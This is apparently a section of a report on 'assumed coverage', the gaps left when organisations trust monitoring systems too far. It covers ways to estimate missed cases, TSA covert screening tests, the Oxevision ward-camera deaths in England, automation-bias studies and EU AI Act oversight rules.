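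Staff can get more from the same effort by sampling where misses are likely, as Blair and Maron did. Many monitors score each item, so staff can sample the items just below the cutoff. Suppose 5,000 unflagged items have scores in that range. Staff examine 500 of them and find 15 relevant ones, which suggests 150 misses in this group, with an interval of about 84 to 247. Even 84 misses would bring recall down to 83%, so recall is very probably no higher than that, and staff have shown this with a third of the original effort.

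But they know nothing about the other 95,000 items. If they examine 1,000 of those and find no relevant ones, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 285 more misses. Sampling near the cutoff is therefore a good way to show that a monitor misses many cases, but not that it misses few.

The estimate also depends on whether the people examining the sample can recognise a relevant case. If they overlook half of the relevant cases, the estimated number of misses will be about half what it should be, and the monitor will look better than it is. Blair considers this a general weakness of recall studies, because the less thoroughly evaluators look for missed documents, the higher the recall they report.

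Examiners may look less carefully if they know that a monitor has already passed every item they are reviewing. Staff can reduce this effect by mixing in some flagged items without telling examiners which are which. The flagged items also show how often examiners overlook a relevant case, although these items may be easier to recognise than the ones the monitor missed.

### Comparing what two sources find

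An organisation that already has a second way of finding relevant cases can estimate how many its monitoring system misses without examining the cases the system didn't flag. Suppose a hospital uses sensors to detect patients' falls. In one year the sensors find 300 falls, staff and patients separately report 200, and 120 falls appear on both lists.

The sensors found 120 of the 200 reported falls, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the other falls, then the 300 they detected are 60% of the total:

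300 × 200 / 120 = 500

The two lists contain 380 different falls between them, so 120 falls are on neither. The sensors' coverage is 60%, provided each detection alerted somebody. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. They catch and mark some animals, release them, and then check what share of a second catch is marked.

The calculation assumes that the sensors are no more likely to detect a reported fall than an unreported one. This is often false, because some cases are easier to detect by any method. The sensors and the staff may both easily detect a fall on an open ward in the daytime, but both may miss a patient who slips in a bathroom at night and gets up unaided. The next table shows how 800 falls could produce the same two lists.

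| Kind of fall | True number | Found by sensors | Reported | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 150 | 140 | 105 |
| Hidden | 600 | 150 | 60 | 15 |
| All | 800 | 300 | 200 | 120 |

The bottom row has the same 300, 200 and 120, so the hospital would again estimate 500 falls. The true total is 800, which means that coverage is 37.5% rather than the estimated 60%, and 420 falls are on neither list rather than the estimated 120. The two lists overlap so much because they contain most of the same obvious falls, but the hospital would take the overlap as evidence that the sensors find most falls of every kind.

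The usual formula for sampling error also relies on the two sources working independently, so the hospital could not use it to detect the underestimate. It gives a range of about 455 to 545 falls, which looks precise but is far below 800.

If the hospital can tell the two kinds of fall apart, it can do the calculation separately for each. Here that gives 150 × 140 / 105 = 200 obvious falls and 150 × 60 / 15 = 600 hidden ones, which is correct. In practice the second figure would be rough, because only 15 hidden falls appear on both lists. A third source, such as requests for X-rays after a fall, can help statisticians estimate how strongly the sources overlap, but it provides no information about falls that no source would ever record.

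Staff behaviour can push the estimate in either direction. If nurses file some reports only because a sensor's alarm brought them to the room, the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. If they don't report some falls because the sensors have already logged them, the overlap will be too small and the total too high. With only 60 falls on both lists, for example, the estimate would be 1,000. Spelling mistakes and wrong dates also reduce the overlap and raise the estimate, because they make one fall look like two.

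False entries also distort the estimate. If 50 of the 300 sensor detections were patients sitting down heavily, the calculation would count them as falls. Someone has to confirm the cases on each list before comparing the lists. The method takes little work when both lists already exist and are accurate, but otherwise it can take weeks.

### Seeded tests and how many to run

A seeded test shows whether an alert arrives, and it can also help estimate recall or coverage. Testers know how many relevant cases they put in, so they can count how many the monitor missed. The table shows how many tests are needed to establish, with 95% confidence, that a monitor catches at least a given share of cases like those in the test.

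| Share to establish | Tests needed if the monitor catches all | Tests needed if it misses one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |
| At least 99% | 299 | 473 |

A monitor that catches exactly 90% of cases would catch 29 in a row only about 5% of the time. An organisation that runs five tests and sees five alerts has shown much less than it may think, because a monitor that catches only 55% of cases has about a 5% chance of catching all five.

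Showing that a monitor is bad takes far fewer tests than showing that it is good. If it misses 19 out of 20 test cases, the true miss rate for such cases is very probably above 75%, and the organisation can start looking for the cause without running another hundred tests.

These calculations apply only to cases that resemble the tests. Testers tend to choose clear examples, partly because they want to be sure that a missed test is the monitor's fault and not theirs. The monitor described earlier caught 95% of blatant cases and 20% of slight ones, so testers who used only blatant cases would report a 95% detection rate even if most real cases were slight. Copying past cases doesn't solve this, because testers can copy only the cases that somebody found.

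A better approach is to test each kind of case separately and weight the results by how common each kind is. If nobody knows how common the hard cases are, the organisation can report each kind's result without averaging them.

### What covert tests at airports have shown

The best-known seeded tests take place at airports. Undercover investigators try to carry simulated weapons or explosives past the checkpoints of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers in the United States. They succeeded 95% of the time in tests by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, according to an account reposted by Techyes (2015). After another round of tests two years later, an ABC News source cited by Fortune (2017) put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80%.

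John Roth, the inspector general in 2015, told Congress that his team had tested the checkpoint as a whole. The failures involved equipment, procedures and human error. A laboratory test of a scanner would have measured only whether the machine could recognise a weapon. The covert tests also checked whether the officer looked at the screen and searched the right bag, so they were a better measure of how well passengers were protected.

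The 95% miss rate comes from tests in which investigators hid items on purpose, so it is not the share of all weapons that checkpoints miss. A passenger who has forgotten about a gun in a backpack makes no effort to conceal it. The tests are probably more informative about deliberate attackers, the case that worries people most. The fall from 95% to 80% does not prove that screening improved, because the investigators may have used different items or hidden them less well.

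Outsiders can't easily judge how difficult the tests are. The US Government Accountability Office left the results and the details of screening procedures out of its public report because they were classified or sensitive (GAO, 2019). It did disclose that TSA had found deficiencies in its own covert testing process in 2015.

According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, Roth said that TSA's internal tests had produced similar figures. Passengers may have assumed that checkpoints caught nearly everything, but at least some of the people running them already knew that they didn't.

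A more recent dispute comes closer to assumed coverage. In July 2025 Kristi Noem, then Homeland Security Secretary, ended the general requirement for passengers to take off their shoes, saying that TSA was "fully confident" its newer screening technology would keep travellers safe without it. IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* describes a classified inspector general's report, completed that November, which found that many of the full-body scanners could not effectively scan shoes. The audit included covert tests. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in 2026 that the agency had still not responded after five months.

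Officials dropped a check and expressed confidence in the remaining machines, which had a gap in what they could detect. But a public statement in support of a popular policy is weak evidence of what an official privately believed. The IBTimes UK headline also mentions a TSA warning about the scanners. If Noem had received that warning before she changed the rule, she knew about the gap and accepted it.

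The episode also shows that a change in procedure can make earlier test results obsolete. While passengers still took off their shoes and put them through an X-ray machine, a covert test would not have revealed what the body scanners could miss in shoes.

### Rare, hidden and disputed cases

Random sampling works badly when relevant cases are rare. If only one of 100,000 unflagged items is relevant, a sample of 1,500 has a 1.5% chance of including it. Comparing two sources takes less effort because it starts with cases that somebody has found, but the estimate is unstable when the numbers are small. If a monitor finds six cases and staff report four, with two on both lists, the estimated total is 12. One more shared case would reduce it to eight, and one fewer would raise it to 24.

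Seeded tests suit rare cases best, because testers can create as many cases as they need. Most of the effort goes into making the cases realistic. Running 59 tests of a software filter may take an afternoon, while running 59 covert tests at airports means sending investigators to checkpoints around the country.

Hidden cases are those an expert would not recognise even when examining them, such as fentanyl thefts that leave matching records. An auditor who samples 1,500 matching records will find no thefts, and the rule of three will produce a reassuring but meaningless figure. The hospital needs evidence that doesn't come from the records, such as a list of staff who seemed unwell at work. But that list would leave out thieves who sell the drugs, and the hospital's software may miss them too, so an estimate based on comparing the two sources would probably be too low.

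Seeded tests can help with some hidden cases. With approval from the people responsible for drug security, a hospital could have a trusted employee remove a vial and falsify the record. The hospital would learn whether its software catches that method of theft, but not how many employees steal that way.

Qualified people disagree about whether some cases are relevant. Seeded tests reveal little about these disputed cases, because testers mostly choose cases that everyone would want caught. Random sampling is more suitable, as long as more than one expert judges the sample and the organisation reports how much the result depends on whose judgment it uses.

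In the Redgrave study, the recall estimate depended on an expert's judgements of 1,000 documents. After he had judged them, the researchers showed him an AI system's reasons for treating some documents as relevant when he had not. In 151 close calls, he changed ten documents from irrelevant to relevant and moved six more to borderline. If those ten really were relevant, the sample contained 83 relevant documents instead of 73, and the human team's recall would be between 57% and 69%, depending on how many of the ten it had found. Cameron points out that nobody checked whether the expert's changes were correct, or whether the AI's reasons could also have led him to change his mind about documents he had marked relevant.

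By contrast, when Blair and Maron gave their lawyers some of the same documents again weeks or months later, the lawyers never changed a judgement from relevant to irrelevant or the reverse. Their consistency makes the 20% figure more trustworthy, although they could have been consistently wrong. The study took two researchers and six support staff six months and cost almost half a million dollars. This was about 0.2% of the sum at stake in the lawsuit, but few organisations would spend as much to check a monitor that protects something less valuable.

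No method gives a usable number when cases are too rare to sample or impossible to recognise, every available source misses the same ones, and nobody can create a realistic test. Careful theft by an insider can meet these conditions, and so can abuse that the victim is too frightened to report. In such situations, the organisation should describe its coverage as unknown rather than calculate a figure from only the cases it can find.

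An organisation that can't estimate how many cases its system misses may still be able to establish a minimum, which can be enough to act on. Blair and Maron never learned how many relevant documents were in the database the lawyers searched, and thought they might have found fewer than half of those the lawyers had missed. But they found enough to show that the lawyers had stopped searching far too early.

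## Deciding which human checks to keep

Once an organisation knows roughly which cases its monitor misses, it has to decide whether people should keep looking for them. Mental health hospitals in England faced this decision when they installed Oxevision, a camera system that monitors patients in their bedrooms.

### What Oxevision detects

Staff on mental health wards check each patient at set intervals, partly because some patients may harm themselves. Essex Partnership University NHS Foundation Trust (EPUT), which runs mental health hospitals in Essex, has four levels of observation. Patients at the second level need at least four checks an hour, at unpredictable times.

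Oxevision lets staff look into a patient's bedroom without opening the door. An infrared-sensitive camera in the room connects to a screen in the nurses' station and to tablets that staff carry. Staff can press a button to see up to 15 seconds of clear video and measure the patient's pulse and breathing rate. The system also tracks the patient's position and alerts staff to certain movements. The table is based on EPUT's *Standard Operating Procedure for the use of the Oxehealth Oxevision* (2022) and the *Transcript of Hearing 14 October 2025* (2025) from the Lampard Inquiry, a public inquiry into the deaths of mental health inpatients in Essex.

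| Event | Response of the system |
|---|---|
| Patient spends more than three minutes in the bathroom | Alert |
| Patient stays in the doorway for more than three minutes | Alert |
| Patient enters a known blind spot in the bedroom | Warning |
| Patient is in danger inside the bathroom | No picture, and no alert until three minutes have passed |
| Pulse or breathing becomes dangerously slow | No alert |
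| Patient moves while staff are taking a reading | Usually no reading |

The 2022 procedure also lists a "no activity" alert, which the system raises when it detects no activity from the patient for 30 or 50 seconds, depending on the site. EPUT's 2025 safety document states that the system gives no alerts for pulse or breathing, although the name "no activity" could lead a nurse to expect an alarm if a patient stopped breathing. Staff learn of a pulse or breathing problem only if they take a reading.

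Zephan Trent, an EPUT executive, told the inquiry that Oxevision was there to assist staff, who should still observe patients in person, going to the bedroom door at night. Under the 2022 procedure, however, staff were to watch the video at night to avoid disturbing patients. They were to visit only if the patient was out of view, something worried them, or they had tried twice to get a reading they needed and failed.

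EPUT issued this version in October 2022, three months after two patients died on wards with Oxevision. From then on, a nurse who checked a sleeping patient by camera could have been following the written procedure. The document also stated that it did not replace the trust's observation policy, so anyone who read both might reasonably have been confused.

### What the inquests heard

Morgan-Rose Hart, 18, was a patient at an EPUT unit in Harlow. On 6 July 2022 Oxevision alerted staff that she was in her bathroom. Someone reset the alert without checking on her, according to *Morgan-Rose Hart*, an account from her mother's barristers at Doughty Street Chambers. Staff found her unresponsive more than 50 minutes later, and she died on 12 July. The inquest jury found that neglect had contributed to her death and that staff had falsified observation records. It also found that staff were mainly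 observing patients through Oxevision, against trust policy, although most of them had not been trained to use it.

The bathroom alert reached staff, so the system did not miss this case. The wider habit of observing patients by camera is closer to assumed coverage. In a report summarised by Patient Safety Learning, the coroner was still concerned that some staff might be using Oxevision instead of face-to-face checks. But staff may have known that a camera was worse than a visit and used it to save time.

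Ineffective training is one way the wrong belief could have formed. Michael Nolan died in an EPUT hospital two days before Hart. *Neil Shastri Hurst represents family at inquest* (No5 Barristers' Chambers, 2024) reports that the jury at Nolan's inquest found that staff had not been effectively told in training that Oxevision was no alternative to face-to-face observation.

The evidence of what staff believed is better in Nicholas Markham's case. He died in April 2024 in the care of a mental health service, after many hours overnight without a physical check. The law firm Ison Harrison, whose account is sympathetic to his family, says the inquest heard that Oxevision raises no alarm if a patient stops breathing. Staff rarely recorded his pulse and breathing that night. They repeatedly noted "movement" and did not consistently go to see him when a reading failed. He had already died when they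 made their last entry, which described him as asleep. The coroner found that some staff had misunderstood the system's purpose and were unduly reassured by it.

This is evidence of a mistaken belief, a gap in the monitor and a missing check, which together make a documented case of assumed coverage. However, the coroner concluded in May 2026 that Markham died of natural causes and that earlier intervention would not have saved him.

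Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* quotes an inspection report by the Care Quality Commission, England's health regulator, about another case, a patient's death at St Charles Hospital in London in March 2023. Staff had not sufficiently monitored the patient and had relied on the Oxevision monitoring system, which was switched off. The trust dismissed three people.

### How staff used the system

Trent accepted that EPUT's staff "have over relied on Oxevision at times". The Lampard Inquiry also examined a month of 2024 usage figures for the 18-bed Ardleigh Ward. Staff tried to take a reading 35,665 times and got one 9,413 times (26%).

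If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, two attempts in a row would both fail 54% of the time. Staff following the 2022 procedure would then have had to visit in person after more than half of their checks. A safeguard that looks sensible can require so many visits that busy staff start to skip them.

Staff may have made some of the attempts just to see the clear video, which the same button opens, and not to take a reading. On the busiest day, they pressed the button 1,676 times between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., while checking all 18 patients four times an hour would have required only 864 attempts. Trent agreed that staff might have been using the button to watch patients, but said the figures alone could not show why so many attempts failed.

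The system also raised between 159 and 269 alerts a day on this ward. Staff reset between 59% and 86% of each day's alerts within 15 seconds, although EPUT's rules required them to see the patient first. Trent pointed out that some staff may already have been beside the patient or have just checked on them, but 15 seconds is too short for most people to reach a bedroom from elsewhere on a ward. If each visit took two minutes, responding properly to 269 alerts would take about nine hours of staff time.

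An earlier death had shown that staff might silence the alerts. Elise Sebastian, 16, died at an EPUT unit in April 2021. She was supposed to have one-to-one care, but staff left her alone for 28 minutes while the alert system was muted, according to Patient Safety Learning (2025), which summarises a BBC report. EPUT then found no practical way to stop staff turning down the fixed monitors, but it did lock the volume on the tablets.

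Trent said that staff generally liked the system, and that some had told him it helped them save lives and respond to incidents more quickly. Their accounts deserve some weight, because an inquiry into deaths is unlikely to cover every patient an alert helped. But the accounts do not show how often the system helped, or whether staff would have found those patients anyway.

### The manufacturer's reply and NHS guidance

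Oxehealth, which makes Oxevision, says the system can reduce falls and self-harm. Its founder, Lionel Tarassenko, told Democracy for Sale that there was no evidence that "appropriate use" of Oxevision had contributed to any inpatient's death. That may be true, but it leaves out much of what the inquests criticised. A hospital has to judge a monitor by how its staff will use it, including at night and when they are short of time.

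Independent evidence for these benefits is thin. A review commissioned by NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, looked at nine studies of Oxevision along with other research. It found insufficient evidence that surveillance technology on mental health wards was improving safety or cutting costs. Eight of the nine studies reported conflicts of interest connected to Oxehealth. Tarassenko replied that independent clinicians had written the papers and kept editorial control.

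A weak study design can make a result wrong, whereas a conflict of interest does not in itself. The Lampard Inquiry (2026) asked two Oxford statisticians, Christl Donnelly and Maria Christodoulou, to appraise 45 papers on Oxevision. They explained that when a study compares a ward before and after a change, any difference may be due to something else, such as new staffing. Comparing several wards with Oxevision to several without it over the same period would be more convincing.

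NHS England published principles for digital technology on mental health wards in early 2025. According to Oxehealth, the principles state that any decision to use the technology "must be based on consent". NHS England also told trusts to review their use of camera monitoring. In 2022, EPUT treated patients as consenting when they were admitted, and could take up to 72 hours to decide whether to switch off the system for someone who objected.

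Asking for consent properly will probably mean the system is switched off in more rooms. There is a good reason to exclude these rooms, and the St Charles case shows why staff on every shift need to know which ones they are.

The guidance may change again. Opening the July 2026 hearings, the chair of the Lampard Inquiry (2026) said she shared some of the concerns that families and their lawyers had raised about ward technology and resuscitation. She planned to hear more evidence in October before deciding whether to consider interim recommendations.

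### Four options for the human check

An organisation that installs a monitor can keep the existing human check in full, limit it to a random sample of cases, aim it at the monitor's known gaps, or drop it. These options can take very different amounts of staff time. In the earlier example, a monitor catches 648 of 1,000 relevant cases in a stream of 100,000, with no false alarms. Suppose that checking a case takes two minutes, that people recognise 70% of the missed cases they examine, and that 200 of the 352 misses are in a group of 10,000 cases that the monitor is known to handle badly.

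| Human check on cases without an alert | Hours a year | Missed cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 3,312 | 246 |
| Random 5% sample | 166 | 12 |
| Aimed at the known gap | 333 | 140 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

The aimed check finds more than half as many cases as the full check in a tenth of the time. The sample finds few cases, but it can reveal unknown gaps and lets the organisation estimate the monitor's miss rate. Many organisations would benefit from combining the aimed check and the sample. A full check makes sense when one missed case could lead to a death and the organisation does not know where its monitor fails.

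On a ward with Oxevision, checks aimed at the system's gaps would cover patients whose readings fail, patients at risk of sudden physical illness, and everyone in a room where the system is off. The bathroom alert already works this way, because it sends staff to a place the camera cannot see. Markham's inquest showed the weakness of this approach, because his carers had instructions to visit when a reading failed but did not consistently do so. The organisation therefore also has to check that staff carry out these checks.

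A check may also have purposes other than finding the monitor's misses. Trent agreed that a visit gives staff a chance to build a relationship with a patient, which they lose when they observe through a screen. A hospital that counted only the emergencies each method detected would overlook this benefit.

### When dropping the check makes sense

There is a serious case for dropping human checks. They cost money, they can wake patients, and people who repeat the same check all night get tired. They may also be less reliable than their records suggest. BBC News' *Nottingham hospital staff falsified records on patient who died* reports that an inquest jury found staff had missed 17 observations in the hours before a patient's death. CCTV showed staff logging checks on an iPad when they were nowhere near him.

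Healthcare Management's *NHS Trust admits inaccurate patient records after coroner's criticism* reports a similar discrepancy in north London. Staff recorded observations at 4.30, 5.30 and 6.30 a.m., but CCTV showed observations at 4.48 and 6.18.

The time on a tablet entry shows only when somebody pressed a button, and the Nottingham staff had pressed theirs without seeing the patient. Trent said that staff could not falsify observations on EPUT's tablets because the software marks late entries. This prevents someone from filling in a whole night's record in the morning, but not from making an entry on time without seeing the patient.

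A monitor with known gaps could catch more cases than the human check it replaces. Suppose the monitor catches 65 of 100 relevant cases and people catch 50. The higher count favours the monitor, but the decision also depends on how many of the same cases both catch.

| Caught by | Cases |
|---|---|
| Both | 35 |
| Monitor only | 30 |
| People only | 15 |
| Neither | 20 |

Without the human check, the organisation would miss the 15 cases that only people catch. Dropping the check is reasonable if those cases are minor or if the time saved would prevent more harm elsewhere, but not if the cases are patients who have stopped breathing.

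To decide which human checks to keep, an organisation has to run each one alongside the monitor before dropping any, so that it knows what the check catches. It should count the checks people actually make, not those in the records, and separate the results by kind of case. It also needs a reliable way to notice if the monitor stops working, and enough trained staff to bring a dropped check back if that happens.

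### Whether the remedies work

An organisation that keeps the human check still has to make sure that people don't rely on the monitor and check less carefully. Telling them that the monitor is imperfect has not worked well. In Skitka's experiments, students overlooked many of the events their aid missed, even after warnings or training.

Experiencing a failure may be more effective than hearing about one. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), in which 24 people ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. During training, the aid made mistakes for some participants and always worked for the others. In the main test, everyone could check the aid's diagnoses against the underlying readings, and those who had experienced failures looked up significantly more of the readings they needed to do so.

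That is a change in behaviour, and Bahner and colleagues cautioned that it might not be enough to prevent all errors. With so few participants, the size of the benefit is also very uncertain. The aid erred by giving wrong diagnoses, whereas assumed coverage concerns cases in which the monitor reports nothing. A hospital could adapt the method by putting a non-breathing training dummy in a monitored bed. Trainees would watch the screen and find that no alarm sounded.

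Another remedy is to give the automated task back to people from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tried this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants flew a simulated aircraft for three 30-minute sessions while an automated system monitored the engine. All the groups were poor at noticing the automation's failures during the first 40 minutes. One group then monitored the engine themselves for ten minutes before the automation took over again. In a second group, only people who had been poor at noticing failures did this. Both groups later noticed significantly more failures than people whose automation had run throughout.

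The improvement lasted for the rest of the experiment, which was only about 40 minutes. Both this study and Bahner's took place in laboratories, so they do not show whether the benefit would last for months on a ward. Returning to manual checks can also show what the staff and the monitor each miss. If staff make every check in person for one shift a week while the monitor runs unseen, a supervisor can compare the two records afterwards.

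Showing on the screen what the monitor does not cover takes little effort and puts the information where staff need it. Oxevision already does some of this. EPUT's procedure describes a separate tile for a patient who has moved out of the monitored area and a "turned off" label for a room where the system is disabled. If the screen at St Charles had a similar label, it did not stop staff from relying on the system.

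A more promising version would change what staff can record. The last entry for Markham was "asleep", which does not show whether anyone saw him breathing. The software could instead require staff to choose between "saw breathing in person", "measured breathing by camera" and "breathing not checked". Staff could still lie, but they could no longer skip the question by accident. Nobody appears to have tested this change, so a hospital should try it on a few wards first and compare them with others.

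### Whether a second layer helps

Keeping both a monitor and a human check may not be safer than having either alone. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear safety, made a similar argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which discusses proposals to add more guards at nuclear sites. Each new guard is also a potential thief or saboteur. Guards may do less because they expect others to be watching, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks.

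The first two problems have close parallels in monitoring. A monitor creates new work, such as responding to the alerts on Ardleigh Ward, which takes time from other checks. People may also look less carefully because they know a monitor is running. This may partly explain why, in the mammography experiment, readers with computer aid recalled fewer of the cancers the aid had missed than readers without it.

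Defenders of redundancy can reply that a second layer often helps even when it weakens the first. Suppose that people working alone miss 20% of relevant cases and a monitor misses 35%. If the two miss cases independently, and staff act on every alert, both will miss only 7%:

0.35 × 0.20 = 0.07

Now suppose people become much less careful once the monitor is installed and overlook half of the cases it misses. The combined miss rate rises to 17.5%, well above the 7% a planner would have expected but still below the original 20%. People would have to overlook more than 57% of this monitor's misses before the combination did worse than people alone.

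That calculation assumes that staff act on every alert. If they dismiss 10% of correct alerts without looking, the losses are:

0.35 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.24

At 24%, the combination is worse than having no monitor. Sagan's objection therefore depends on how many of the monitor's misses people still find and how many of its correct alerts they dismiss, both of which an organisation can measure.

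An organisation can also make its layers more independent. A nurse could look at the patient before looking at the screen, and visit at times set by the care plan instead of waiting for an alert. A manager could ask someone from another ward to do some of the checks. The two layers will still not be fully independent, because a patient who is hard to see on camera may also be hard to see from the door.

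### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias. The Act describes this bias as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to follow the supplier's instructions, monitor how the system operates, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If deployers have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the supplier and the authorities and stop using it.

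Most of these duties do not apply yet, because a law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses listed in the Act, such as certain uses in policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The Act does not govern a hospital's use of Oxevision in England, though it could apply to a similar system in an EU country.

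Even then, the two articles do not expressly require a deployer to measure how many cases its system misses, or to keep a human check on cases without an alert. An organisation that tracked alerts and faults might reasonably think it was monitoring the system's operation, although neither would reveal the missed cases. It is also unclear whether the warning about relying on "output" covers someone who relies on the lack of an alert. To avoid assumed coverage, an organisation will have to do more than follow these articles.

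### A coverage statement

An organisation can write down what its monitor covers, in a statement short enough for staff to read at the start of a shift. The example below is for an imaginary ward with a camera system like Oxevision, and all the test results are invented.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does the system watch? | Patients in 16 of the 18 bedrooms. It alerts staff when someone has been in a bathroom for three minutes. |
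| What does it not watch? | Anything inside a bathroom. It gives no alert if a patient's pulse or breathing slows or stops. It is switched off in rooms 4 and 11. |
| What was the last measured miss rate? | In September 2026, 3 of 60 bathroom tests produced no alert on any tablet (5%, with a 95% interval of 1% to 14%). Staff visited before resetting 49 of the other 57 alerts. |
| Who checks the rest? | The nurse named on the shift list visits every patient at the intervals in the care plan and confirms that they are breathing. The ward manager compares 20 recorded visits a week with corridor CCTV. |
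| When does this statement expire? | On 31 March 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the software, the alert settings or the layout of a room. |

The miss rate applies only to the bathroom alert. Since the system gives no alert when a patient stops breathing, its miss rate for that emergency is 100%, and the nurse's visits are the only protection. If nobody has measured a miss rate, the statement should list it as "not measured" instead of using the supplier's figure.

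The expiry conditions matter because coverage can change even when nobody has touched the monitor. According to EPUT's procedure, Oxehealth sets up the software for each room's layout, so moving a bed can make it less accurate. Staff who move a bed have to tell Oxehealth and go back to manual observations in that room until the company has recalibrated the system.
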